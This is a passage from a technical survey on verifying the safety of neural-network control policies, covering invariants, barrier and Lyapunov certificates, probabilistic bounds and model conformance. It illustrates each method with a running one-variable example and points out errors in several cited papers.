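A set with this last property is called *inductive*. For the two-sided policy, one can try the interval [−r, r]. The largest next state is 0.5r + 0.1, which is at most r whenever r is at least 0.2. The interval must also contain [−1, 1] and stay above −2, so any r with 1 ≤ r < 2 gives a proof.

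Hosseini and colleagues use two searches. The first starts from the initial set and adds successors until no new states appear, which gives the smallest invariant. The second starts from the whole state space and applies the one-step map repeatedly. If the two-sided system can only be in [−4, 4], the second search gives [−2.1, 2.1] after one step and [−1.15, 1.15] after two. Every run is therefore in [−1.15, 1.15] from step 2 onwards, wherever it started, so only steps 0 and 1 remain to be checked. The second search works when the policy moves all states closer together. It fails for the original policy without disturbance, because a state of −4 stays at −4, but the first search succeeds there immediately.

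The set of all safe states, the most obvious candidate for an invariant, often fails because it includes states that no run visits but that can lead to unsafe states. Suppose the unsafe set for the two-sided policy is [1.2, 1.4] instead. The state 2.6 is safe but can move to 1.3, so the set of safe states is not inductive, even though no run from [−1, 1] gets near 2.6.

*k-induction* deals with some of these cases by looking at several steps together. It requires two checks:

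- no run is unsafe at any of the steps 0 to k − 1
- no sequence of k consecutive safe states, starting anywhere, leads to an unsafe one

Both are constraint problems of the kind used in bounded model checking, except that the second has no condition on the starting state. With k = 1, the second is the ordinary check that failed above. Suppose we have already shown that x stays between −3 and 3. A state that leads into [1.2, 1.4] must be at least 2.2, but no state between −3 and 3 moves above 1.6. So two consecutive safe states never lead to an unsafe one, and k = 2 gives a proof. Without the limit on x, the method fails for every k, because the run 5.2, 2.6, 1.3 can be extended backwards through any number of safe states.

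### Infinite runs that miss a goal

A finite run can refute a safety claim, but refuting the claim that a run eventually reaches a goal requires an infinite run, because a finite one might still reach the goal if continued. A *lasso* is an infinite run with a finite description. It goes through some states, returns to one of them and repeats the loop forever. If the policy has memory, the memory must also return to its earlier value. In the running example without disturbance, the run that starts at −1 stays there, so it is a lasso that never reaches the goal "x is at least 0".

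Some failures are not lassos, so a lasso search would not find them. For example, the run from 1 goes to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, never reaching zero and never repeating a state.

Hosseini and colleagues' published algorithm for lasso search is wrong. At each step it computes the set of states reached by runs that have not yet met the goal, and it reports a lasso if two of these sets overlap. But the overlap may come from two different runs. In the undisturbed running example, with starting states from 0.4 to 1 and the goal "x is at most 0.1", the first two sets are [0.4, 1] and [0.2, 0.5]. These overlap, so the algorithm reports that some run never reaches the goal, although every run reaches it within four steps. A correct test uses the solver to search for a single run that is in the same state at two different times.

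### Unbounded experiments with recurrent policies

Hosseini and colleagues tested the invariant search on a cart balancing a pole. Three recurrent policies had to keep the cart within 1 of the centre and the pole within a given angle (4.5, 6, 9 or 18 degrees) forever. According to the paper, a policy with two layers of 16 units satisfied all four versions, and each proof took between 5 and 12 seconds. A policy with one layer of 16 units failed all four, and each failure took less than three seconds to find. For a policy with 32 units, the search found an invariant for 4.5 degrees after 41 seconds but reached the time limit of 10,000 seconds for 6 and 18 degrees.

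These results are inconsistent. The smallest invariant does not depend on the angle limit, and a pole that stays within 4.5 degrees also stays within 18, so the invariant found for the 32-unit policy should have ended the other searches at the same step. The proofs for the two-layer policy are also doubtful. In the published version, the results table lists three of them under the search that starts from the whole state space, with a stopping depth of one. At that depth the algorithm tests the whole state space, where the cart may be 4.8 from the centre, against a property that allows only 1, so no policy could pass. The error may be in the table rather than in the code, but someone should repeat these proofs before relying on them.

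In a second experiment, a pendulum had to eventually swing up to within a given distance of its highest point. A finite check can prove this kind of claim by showing that every run gets there within some number of steps, which was at most 20 here. Of the three policies, the one with a single layer of 10 units did worst. For the policy with two layers of 10 units, three of the four searches ran out of time. The search uses lassos to refute the claim, so a verdict of "false" is reliable only if the code tests single runs, which the printed algorithm does not do.

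### Cruise control with boxes, octagons and a template

The 2021 method by Bacci and colleagues applies the test for sets that stop growing to policies that choose from a list of actions. It stores the computed states as a union of *template polyhedra*, which are regions whose faces point in directions fixed in advance, called the template. For each action and each region in the current union, a mixed-integer program finds how far the next states extend in each template direction. Whether the proof succeeds depends on the template.

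A box uses one pair of directions for each variable, so it bounds the positions of the front car and the rear car separately. It therefore includes the case where the front car is as far back as possible while the rear car is as far forward as possible. The policy prevents this combination by braking when the gap closes, but the box doesn't record how the two positions are related. The computed gap falls to zero, and the tool reports a crash that cannot happen.

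Octagons bound the sums and differences of pairs of variables as well. One of these differences is the gap between the cars, so the spurious crash disappears. But the octagon also bounds each car's position on the road. The front car moves 2.8 metres per step, so every new set lies further along the road than the earlier ones, and the sets never stop growing.

Bacci and colleagues' own template has eight directions, which bound the gap, the difference in speed, the front car's speed and the rear car's acceleration, but not the cars' positions. Each region therefore extends without limit along the road, and after enough steps the new regions lie inside the old ones. Leaving out the position bounds is sound because it can only make the set larger. The result is still precise enough because the policy observes only the gap and its own car's speed, so it behaves the same way everywhere on the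 road.

The cart-pole template works similarly. It bounds the pole's angle and angular velocity and ignores the cart's position, which the property does not limit. Each policy had a time limit of 300 seconds, and the averages cover only the successful proofs:

| Environment | Proved safe | Steps until the sets stopped growing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
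| Bouncing ball, octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact observations | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, observation errors up to 0.05 | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 s | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 s | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

The initial set printed for cruise control cannot be the one used for these results. It puts the front car at 40 to 50 metres and the rear car at 0 to 10 metres with a speed of 36 metres per second. The gap can therefore be 30 metres while the rear car is 8 metres per second faster than the front one. The rear car can slow by only 1 metre per second each second, so the gap shrinks by 8²/2 = 32 metres before the speeds match. The cars crash even if the rear one brakes the whole time, so no policy is safe from that start. At least one printed value must be wrong, so it is unclear which starting states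 the 20 proofs cover.

A policy that the tool fails to prove safe may still be safe. The tool gives an inconclusive answer as soon as a computed set contains an unsafe state, and it cannot return "falsified". Bacci and colleagues write that only a small fraction of the cruise-control policies remain safe when observations contain errors, but their method only proved that five of them are safe. Observation errors make the driving harder and also widen every computed set, and both effects contribute to the drop from 20 policies proved safe to 5. Simulating the other 17 policies with the worst possible errors could show whether any of them crash.

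Someone also has to design the template. Bacci and colleagues wrote a template by hand for each of the two harder environments, although each template worked for several policies.

### Barrier functions

In a system with many variables, it may be easier to describe an invariant by the sign of a function than by a list of faces. A *barrier function* B assigns a number to every state such that

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
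- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(g(x) + w) ≤ 0 for every w in W

The states with B(x) ≤ 0 then form an invariant. Every run starts with B(x) ≤ 0, and the third condition keeps it there at each step, so the run never enters the unsafe set, where B(x) > 0. The three conditions therefore prove safety for runs of any length, although each concerns at most one step.

For the two-sided policy, B(x) = x² − 1 works. It is at most zero on [−1, 1] and at least 3 on the unsafe set. If x² ≤ 1, the next state is between −0.6 and 0.6, so the next value of B is at most 0.36 − 1 = −0.64.

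A stricter version of the third condition would require that B never increase. This certificate would fail it, because at x = 0 a disturbance of 0.1 raises B from −1 to −0.99. Li and colleagues give a more flexible condition for continuous time. They write h for −B, so that h is positive inside the safe region, and require

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive α. The value of h may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. It stays above h(0)·e^(−αt), which is never negative.

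Control engineers also use *control barrier functions*, which require only that some permitted action satisfies the condition in each state. Such a function proves that a safe action always exists, but not that the trained policy will take it, so engineers often combine the function with software that overrides the policy's unsafe actions while the system runs.

### Lyapunov functions

A *Lyapunov function* V proves that runs converge to a target state. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and shrinks by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step:

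V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x)

After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value. For the two-sided policy without disturbance, V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its previous value at every step, so κ = 0.75.

Checking this inequality on a box is not enough, because a run might leave the box and enter unchecked states. Li and colleagues therefore consider only the states in the box with V below some level ρ, and also require the next state from each of them to be in the box. V cannot rise above ρ along a run from these states, so they form an invariant. They all belong to the *region of attraction*, the set of starting states from which runs converge to the target. If they include the whole initial set and no unsafe states, V also proves safety.

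With a disturbance, runs no longer settle exactly at the target, and the condition gains an extra term:

V(g(x) + w) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x) + ψ(w)

If ψ(w) never exceeds a number ν, then the states with V ≤ ρ form an invariant whenever ν/κ ≤ ρ. For the two-sided policy, the next value of V is

(0.5x + w)² = 0.25x² + xw + w² ≤ 0.5x² + 2w²

since xw is at most 0.25x² + w². So κ is 0.5, ν is 0.02, and any ρ of at least 0.04 works. That corresponds to the interval [−0.2, 0.2], the smallest one found above.

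The level ρ also determines which starting states the proof covers. With ρ = 1, it covers starts from −1 to 1. The check still succeeds for every ρ below 4, so the proof can cover every start strictly between −2 and 2. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) iteratively enlarges the certified region beyond the original training domain without retraining the networks.

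### Learning, checking and repairing a certificate

Nobody can guess a function like x² for a complicated system, so researchers train a neural network to be the certificate, often together with the policy. A common procedure has four steps:

1. Train the certificate on sampled states until it satisfies the conditions there.
2. Search for a state that violates a condition, first with a fast gradient-based attack and then with a verifier.
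3. If there is one, add it to the training data and train again.
4. If the verifier proves that there is none, stop.

The verifier's third possible outcome is running out of time, which leaves the certificate unproved. To check the certificate, a tool such as α,β-CROWN treats the policy, the dynamics and the certificate as one function and applies branch-and-bound to it. States very close to the target are hard to check because V barely changes there, so even a tiny error in the bound hides the decrease. Tools therefore allow a small tolerance or leave out a small region around the target. In continuous time, a proof that leaves out this region shows only that runs enter it and stay there.

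A violation shows that the certificate is invalid, but it doesn't show that the system is unsafe. For the original one-sided policy with the disturbance, B(x) = x² − 1 fails at x = −1 because the next state can be −1.1. If the interval is widened from [−1, 1] to [−1.1, 1.1], the certificate fails at x = −1.1 instead, and the repairs continue until the interval reaches the unsafe set. This system is in fact unsafe, but each counterexample showed only a single step out of the current interval. Training on a larger system may fail because the system is unsafe, the network is too small or the training data are poor.

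*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) points out that as the number of variables grows, the region of attraction occupies a vanishing fraction of the training domain, so nearly all random samples fall outside it and make poor training data. The method instead uses gradients to choose points and enlarges the domain during training.

Training can also target what the verifier will check. In *certified training*, the loss is the verifier's worst-case bound on each of many small boxes, so training reduces the worst possible violation over the whole box rather than at a few points. Li and colleagues report that, for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, this produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

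*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) removes the separate check. Its loss covers whole sets of states, so the barrier function is valid as soon as training converges. The networks in its comparison have only five to ten neurons, and a single layer was not expressive enough for the more complex systems.

### Neural certificates in 2025 and 2026

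According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), the first neural barrier certificates used shallow networks and mixed-integer programs, and later work relied heavily on general logical solvers, whose running time can grow exponentially for deep networks. In 2024, Yang, Dai and colleagues trained policies and Lyapunov functions together and verified them with α,β-CROWN. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) reports that this line of work, from 2019 to 2024, scaled to systems with six to twelve state variables.

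Recent results with complete proofs are mostly at the lower end of that range or below it. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a policy that keeps an iron ball floating in a magnetic field, a system with three state variables. The solver dReal proved the Lyapunov conditions on the chosen domain. The Lyapunov function V decreases over a larger set of states than the certificate can cover within that domain, so the policy probably works from more starting states than the proof guarantees.

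*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports successful verification for the planar quadrotor, which has six state variables, for all four random seeds in each of two settings. Proving that V is positive took seconds. Proving that it decreases took between one and two hours on a CPU and 293 to 506 seconds on a GPU. In the same study, dReal exceeded one hour on much smaller systems, in two of four trials on a pendulum and in three of four on a system with three variables.

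The 2026 competition for network verifiers also includes a Lyapunov benchmark for the planar quadrotor. Ladner and colleagues explain that a small ReLU network replaces the equations of motion so that the verifiers do not have to handle sines and cosines. A proof applies to this network, which only approximates the quadrotor. Each instance covers a random ring of states where the Lyapunov function V lies between two values, so proving a few instances establishes an invariant only if their rings cover the whole region.

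The evidence for safety is often weaker for larger systems. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) trains a Lyapunov function for a quadrotor in three dimensions, but existing verifiers do not directly support the form of its conditions. The evaluation instead simulates runs from a million sampled starting points. It also attacks the certificate, which passes if fewer than about 1% of the attack's samples violate the condition. A proof would have to show that no state violates the condition. Certificates for random systems face similar limits, and *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reaches five dimensions.

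In many of these studies, training shaped the policy to suit the certificate, so the results are little evidence of how often one could find a certificate for a policy already trained for reward alone.

### Do certificates only move the burden?

Marzari and colleagues object that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". Checking a learned certificate is a neural network verification problem with the usual limits on size, and the method adds its own modelling assumptions. The objection also applies to set-based training, which moves the work into training that may not converge.

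The objection is correct, but a certificate check covers only one decision, so error doesn't build up from one decision to the next as it does in a step-by-step analysis. A GPU can also process thousands of boxes at once, because none depends on the result for another.

But the check has to cover the whole region the certificate describes, including states that no run visits. Dividing the range of each variable into ten parts gives a million boxes with six variables and a trillion with twelve. Branch-and-bound avoids checking many of these boxes, but the number of variables still matters more than it does when a proof follows only a narrow set of runs, as CORA's does for the 12-variable quadrotor.

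Invariants are most useful for systems that have few variables and run for a long time. No tool in the 2026 competition verified the cart-pole benchmark for its full initial set over ten seconds. Bacci and colleagues had already proved three of their own cart-pole policies safe for all time, with the same step length of 0.02 seconds. Their safety property limited the pole's angle but allowed the cart to roll any distance.

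## Bounding the probability of reaching an unsafe state

The two-sided policy has an invariant because its disturbance never exceeds 0.1, but many models of noise have no such limit. Suppose the disturbance in the running example follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1. The original policy leaves x = −1 unchanged, so a single disturbance of −1 or less makes the run unsafe at the first step. The chance of this is about 8 in 10²⁴. A method that checks whether any run can reach the unsafe set must still return "yes", just as it would if the chance were one half.

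In *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Bacci (2021) considers several ways chance can enter the closed loop: imperfect sensors, actuators that fail to carry out an action, and policies that choose their actions at random.

### Ten steps, twenty steps and forever

Let pₖ(x) be the probability that a run from x enters the unsafe set within k steps. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute it with a recursion:

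- pₖ(x) = 1 if x is unsafe
- p₀(x) = 0 if x is safe
- otherwise, pₖ(x) is the average of pₖ₋₁ over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities

pₖ(x) never decreases as k grows, and its limit is the probability that a run from x ever reaches an unsafe state. A safety requirement sets an upper bound on pₖ(x), such as 0.001, for every starting state x.

Now let w in the running example be either +0.1 or −0.1, each with probability 1/2. The chance of failing within one step from −1.9 is 1/2, and the chance of failing within two steps from −1.8 is 1/4. From −1, the state reaches −2 within ten steps only if all ten disturbances are −0.1, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Within 20 steps, the probability rises to 2.7%.

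Over unlimited time, failure is certain. No run goes above 1, and 23 disturbances of −0.1 in a row take a run from 1 to the unsafe set. A run that starts lower gets there no later. Every block of 23 steps therefore has at least a 1 in 2²³ (about 8.4 million) chance of ending in failure, whatever happened before. The probability of surviving n blocks is at most (1 − 1/2²³)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The same argument applies to any system that has a fixed positive chance of failing within a bounded number of steps from every state that can recur.

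The argument gives a time to failure that is far too long. Tracking the averages of x and x² shows that a run starting from −1 lasts between 300 and 375 steps on average.

### Grouping states into regions

With continuous states, the recursion soon involves too many values to list. Bacci tried listing every state to three decimal places, and going beyond six steps would have taken more than five hours. An *interval Markov decision process* replaces the states with a finite number of regions. Each move from one region to another has a range of probabilities, because the probability may differ between states in the same region.

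Bacci and Parker use this model for *probabilistic policies*, which give each action a probability and then draw one at random. Such policies can help when an opponent would exploit predictable behaviour or when the policy cannot see the whole state. The network computes a score z for each action, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of action j = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

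The environment itself is deterministic in their experiments, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The method works as follows:

1. Cover the initial set with regions such as boxes or octagons.
2. For each region, use a mixed-integer program to find the lowest and highest score of every action, and convert these into a range of probabilities.
3. If the range for some action is wider than a chosen threshold, split the region and repeat step 2 for both parts.
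4. For every part and every action, enclose the possible next states in a new region.
5. Continue to the horizon, and count a region as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state.

Suppose that in one region the score for "accelerate" lies between 0 and 1 and the score for "brake" between 0 and 0.5. The probability of accelerating is then at least 0.38 and at most e/(e + 1), or 0.73. If accelerating leads to a region with a failure bound of 0.2 and braking to one with a bound of 0, the current region's bound is 0.73 × 0.2, or about 0.15. The solver repeats this calculation backwards from the horizon, always using the worst part of each region and the worst probabilities within the ranges. Bacci and Parker prove that the result is never lower than the true failure probability.

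The printed formula for the highest probability mistakenly uses 1 minus the lowest score for the competing actions, instead of the lowest score itself. If two actions both have a score of exactly 0, each has probability 0.5, but the formula gives an upper bound of 0.27, so a program that followed it literally would be unsound.

To decide whether to split a region, the tool first samples 1,000 states in it. If their probabilities differ by more than the threshold, it splits the region without solving the exact problem. It places the cut where it best separates sampled states in which the policy is likely to choose a given action from those in which it is not. It does not cut off very thin slices, because they would greatly increase the number of regions for little gain.

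Regions that are too coarse can make the bound useless. In the running example, dividing the states from −2 to −1 into five cells, each 0.2 wide, gives a bound of 62%. A disturbance of −0.1 moves only part of a cell into the next one down, but the bound has to cover the worst case, in which every downward disturbance moves the state down a cell and every upward one leaves it in the same cell. Five downward disturbances out of ten are then enough to fail. With cells 0.1 wide, each disturbance moves a cell exactly onto its neighbour, and the bound equals the true probability, 1 in 1,024.

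### Bounds for three trained policies

The table shows some of Bacci and Parker's results. With "merging", the tool saves time by treating a new region as an earlier one that contains it. Most of the horizons are the longest the tool could handle in three hours.

| Environment | Steps | Regions | Merging | Failure probability at most | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | boxes | yes | 63% | 30 min |
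| Bouncing ball | 20 | boxes | no | 0.6% | 91 min |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | octagons | yes | 0% | 33 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | yes | 7.8% | 60 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | no | 3.1% | 152 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | custom template | yes | 47% | 70 min |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | boxes | yes | 5.7% | 71 min |

The analysis with octagons proves that the ball never fails within 20 steps, so the 63% bound in the first row comes entirely from the abstraction. For cruise control, the bounds range from 3.1% to 62% across all settings. A high bound is therefore weak evidence that a policy is dangerous.

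The cruise-control task also has a problem that the short horizon hides. At the start, the rear car may be 3 metres behind the front one and 4 metres per second faster, and it can slow by only 1 metre per second each second. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, as in the 2021 version of this benchmark, the cars collide by the ninth step even under full braking. For any policy, the true worst-case probability of a collision is then at most 3.1% by the seventh step and reaches 100% by the ninth.

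### Certificates that hold on average

A *supermartingale* is a quantity whose average next value is never higher than its present value. It can bound the failure probability over unlimited time, much as a barrier function proves that failure is impossible. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, look for a function B with three properties:

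- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state
- from every safe state, the average of B at the next step is at most B(x)

The probability that a run from x ever becomes unsafe is then at most B(x). If it were higher, the average of B would rise above its starting value, because B is at least 1 when a run becomes unsafe and never negative on the other runs.

Suppose a run in the running example starts at −1 and ends successfully if it reaches 0. The function B(x) = −x/2 is 0 at the goal and 1 at the unsafe state −2, and its average does not change from step to step. Since B(−1) = 1/2, the probability that the run fails is at most 1/2, which is also its exact value.

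If the run continues after reaching 0, failure is certain, so every valid B is at least 1 at the start and the bound is worthless. For such systems, Zhi and colleagues let the average of B rise by up to c per step. If B is at least λ on the unsafe set, then

probability of failure within T steps ≤ (B(x) + cT) / λ

In the running example, let B(x) be (x + 1)² below −1 and 0 elsewhere. This function is 1 at −2 and its expected value rises by at most 0.01 per step, so the bound for T steps is T/100. For ten steps the bound is 10%, about a hundred times the true probability. The same paper gives an exponential version of the bound. With a function that grows tenfold for every 0.1 that x falls below zero, this version lowers the ten-step bound to 0.25%.

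These bounds are much more useful when the policy pushes the state back, as the two-sided policy u = −0.5x does. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1, failure over unlimited time is still certain, because the noise is unbounded. But the average of B(x) = exp(25x²) rises by less than 0.42 per step, and B is at most e²⁵ at the start and at least e¹⁰⁰ in the unsafe set. The probability of failure within 10²⁰ steps is therefore less than 2 in 10²⁴. At ten steps per second, 10²⁰ steps take more than 300 billion years.

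Zhi and colleagues also try to show that a system fails with at least a certain probability, but their published conditions for unlimited time contradict each other. They require B to be higher at the start than in the unsafe set, and also to grow on average from every safe state. B cannot grow as required from states where it is already near its highest value among the safe states, because its values in the unsafe set are lower. Dropping the requirement that B be low in the unsafe set repairs the result.

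In their experiments, Zhi and colleagues average the certified bounds over 10,000 random starting states. This average describes typical safety, so it may not reveal a few very dangerous starting states.

### Learning a certificate and checking it

As with barrier functions, the certificate is usually a trained neural network. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use certificates for reach-avoid properties. The aim is to prove that a run reaches a target before any unsafe state with probability at least ρ. Their function V must be

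- at most 1 at the start
- at least 1/(1 − ρ) in the unsafe set
- lower on average at the next step by some fixed amount, outside the target and wherever V is below 1/(1 − ρ)

A run can become unsafe only if V grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ), which happens with probability at most 1 − ρ. Because V cannot fall below zero, its steady average decrease rules out runs that continue forever without reaching the target. *Training with Hard Constraints* gives the same kind of bound for continuous time, written as 1 − 1/β.

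The verifier has to check that V decreases on average at infinitely many states, so it divides the state space into cells and calculates the average next value of V at the centre of each one. It then adds the most that this average could change between the centre and the edge, which depends on how steep V, the policy and the dynamics are. The result must be lower than V everywhere in the cell. To avoid underestimating the average, the verifier also divides the noise into cells and uses the highest next value of V in each.

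A high ρ makes V steep. For a guarantee of 99.9999%, V has to rise from 1 to a million between the initial set and the unsafe set. If the two sets are a distance of 1 apart, as in the running example, the slope must reach at least 999,999 somewhere, and the cells must be tiny. Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which has to rise only from 0 to 13.8.

If a cell fails the check, the verifier splits it, unless the cell's centre violates a condition. In that case, the verifier returns the cell to training as a counterexample. Training then adjusts both the policy and the certificate, so the guarantee applies only to the adjusted policy.

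Using policies and certificates with three hidden layers of 128 units each, this procedure proved at least a 99.9999% probability of avoiding unsafe states for four problems with two state variables, taking between 42 seconds and three minutes on average. For two problems with three variables, it proved 99.9999% on one and 99.99% on the other. With four variables, it needed up to 90 minutes to prove 99.99% and succeeded for only five of ten random seeds. The number of cells grows too quickly for the method to handle many more variables.

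### Value functions as certificates

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a *value function*, which gives the policy's expected total reward from each state onwards, with later rewards counting for less. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro et al., 2026) proves that, with a suitable reward, this function contains a certificate.

One example is the two-sided policy with w between −0.1 and 0.1, started at x = 100. The run must settle between −1 and 1 without first going below −1. The reward is 1 at every step after the run has settled and 0 before that, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, a settled run has value 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The run from x = 100 takes seven steps to settle, so its value is 0.99⁷ × 100, or 93.2. After the first step, the value is 94.1.

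Let W = 100 − value. W falls from 6.8 to 5.9 in that step and keeps falling until the run settles, after which it stays at zero. It is never negative, so it can serve as a certificate that the run settles. In general, each step towards the goal removes one factor of γ from the expected reward, so on average the value rises and W falls.

The theorem requires a reward that matches the property, so a value function trained for a different reward, such as speed, is not automatically a certificate. Abate and colleagues give two designs for a matching reward. The first may require knowing the states from which the policy never leaves a given set, and computing these is usually unrealistic. The second needs only the property itself but discounts rewards in an unusual way, and it is unknown how well ordinary training works with this discounting. Both designs also need an invariant.

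The experiments used a 20 × 20 grid where a robot sometimes slips sideways. For each of eight properties, they included one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that does not. The certificate conditions held for every policy of the first kind and failed for every policy of the second. PRISM, an established tool for probabilistic systems, confirmed the probabilities.

These certificates prove only that a property holds with probability 1, so a policy that is safe with probability 99.9999% would not get one. One rejected policy satisfied its property with probability 0.83, but the method does not calculate that probability. Abate and colleagues computed the value functions in their tests exactly from a known model and left neural value functions, which contain approximation errors, for future work. An approximate value function is still usable if it passes the check.

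### Guarantees from sampled runs

The simplest way to bound a failure probability is to run the system many times. If each run fails with probability p, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose no run fails. Any p for which such a result would have a chance below 5% can be ruled out with 95% confidence, which leaves

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

To show that p is at most 0.1%, a tester needs 2,995 runs without a failure. A bound of one in a million requires about three million. This number does not depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables, so the method also works for policies that no verifier can handle. The tester must fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good invalidates the confidence level.

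The guarantee holds only for the number of steps and the distribution of starting states used in the test. In the running example, 1,000 successful runs of ten steps from −1 show with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.3%. That bound is correct for ten steps, but the failure probability at 20 steps is 2.7%. If the tester instead draws each start uniformly from the initial set, the ten-step failure probability is zero, because only runs that start at exactly −1 can fail within ten steps. The test then measures the average failure probability over starting states and misses the worst one.

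Finding very rare failures by simulation takes an impractical number of runs. In one set of Bak and Tran's ACAS Xu simulations, about seven of 150 million runs ended in a collision. At that rate, there is an 87% chance that three million runs would include no collisions.

*Importance sampling* makes failures more frequent and corrects for this in the estimate. In the running example, if the simulator draws −0.1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, runs from −1 fail within ten steps 35% of the time. Each failure is weighted by (0.5/0.9)¹⁰, or 0.0028, and the weighted average is again 1 in 1,024. But the tester has to know roughly how failures happen, because a simulator biased towards one kind of failure may almost never produce another. The estimate will then usually be too low.

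*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) shows that sampling alone cannot prove that the probability of reaching a goal is 1 when the environment's transition probabilities are unknown. However many runs succeed, a transition too rare to have appeared might lead to a state from which the goal is unreachable. If the tester knows a lower bound on the transition probabilities, no transition can be arbitrarily rare, so a checkable certificate becomes possible.

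### Which kind of bound to use

| | Interval abstraction | Supermartingale certificate | Sampled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | every starting state, for k steps | every starting state, sometimes for unlimited time | the distribution of starts and the horizon in the test |
| Certainty | proof | proof | confidence level, such as 95% |
| Needs | model of the dynamics and all probabilities | the same, and a function that passes the check | independent runs |
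| Main limit | number of regions | number of state variables | number of runs |
| Rare failures | included, but the bound may be far too high | included, but the bound may be far too high | usually missed if much rarer than 1 in n |

Marzari and colleagues list rare failures over long horizons as an open problem and write that worst-case methods either miss them or overestimate them. A sound worst-case method cannot miss a failure that its model permits within its horizon. Overestimation and short horizons are more common problems. Bacci and Parker's harder tests, for example, cover only six or seven steps.

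When the probability being bounded is very small, both kinds of proof depend heavily on the assumed noise. The bound of 2 in 10²⁴ for the two-sided policy assumes a normal distribution, in which a disturbance of −3 practically never happens. If a fault produces that disturbance once in a million steps, each occurrence makes the run unsafe from any state below 2, and failure within ten million steps is almost certain. Sampled runs on the real system would include these faults at their true rate, but a tester would need about three million steps to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

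## How far a proof carries over to the real system

Every verdict so far is a proven statement about a model of the real system. The proof that the disturbed running example is safe for nine steps assumes that no disturbance exceeds 0.1. If the real disturbance sometimes reaches 0.12, a run from −1 can be at −2.08 after nine steps, even though the proof is correct. Marzari and colleagues list this kind of mismatch among the field's open problems, because most methods assume that the dynamics are known or closely approximated.

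### From prediction errors to a disturbance

When nobody has equations for a system, engineers fit them to recorded transitions, each consisting of a state x, an action u and the next state x′. Least squares, the simplest method, chooses the coefficients a and b in x′ ≈ ax + bu that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors. A neural network can replace the linear formula. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes DiffReach, a tool that computes reachable sets when both the dynamics and the policy are neural networks.

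A safety proof needs a bound on every deviation of the fitted model from the real system, even if the model is accurate on average. A common approach is to choose a disturbance set W that contains all the model's errors on recorded data, but larger errors may still occur. Suppose the fit recovers the running example exactly, w is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, and the engineer has 100 transitions. The largest recorded error is then 0.099 on average. With that bound, the lowest state after ten steps is −1.99, so the ten steps pass verification although the real system can reach −2.

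This mistake is tiny, and under uniform noise the missed run has probability zero. Rare large disturbances are a bigger problem. If one transition in 10,000 has a disturbance of −1, there is a 99% chance that the 100 recorded transitions contain none, in which case the bound will be ten times too small.

### Testing a model against recorded runs

A model conforms to a system if it can reproduce the system's behaviour. *Reachset conformance* requires the model's reachable set to contain the system's at every step. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this is exactly what is needed to transfer a safety property from the model to the system. But nobody can compute the reachable set of a physical machine, so testers compare the model with a finite number of measurements, which can refute conformance but not prove it.

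The test result also depends on how the tester computes the model's reachable sets. In the running example without disturbance, the model's true reachable set after one step is [−1, 0.5], but interval arithmetic gives [−1.5, 1]. A measured state of −1.2 lies inside the larger set, so the model passes. A more precise verifier could then prove that x never falls below −1, even though the real system was measured at −1.2. The 2024 paper therefore requires the sets used for verification to be at least as large as those used in the test.

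Feedback creates another difficulty because testers check reachset conformance for inputs fixed in advance, while a policy chooses its inputs in response to what it observes. Suppose the first output is w₀ and the second is w₁ + u, where w₀ and w₁ are each 1 or −1. They vary independently in the real system but are always equal in the model. For any fixed u, the model and the system have the same reachable outputs at each step, so the model passes the test. But if the policy sets u to minus the first output, the second output is always 0 in the model, while in the real system it can also be 2 or −2.

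*Trace conformance* avoids this by requiring a single run of the model to match the whole recorded sequence of outputs. A policy that receives the same outputs chooses the same actions, so the match still holds when the policy controls the system. *Simulation conformance* also requires the model to reproduce the measured internal states.

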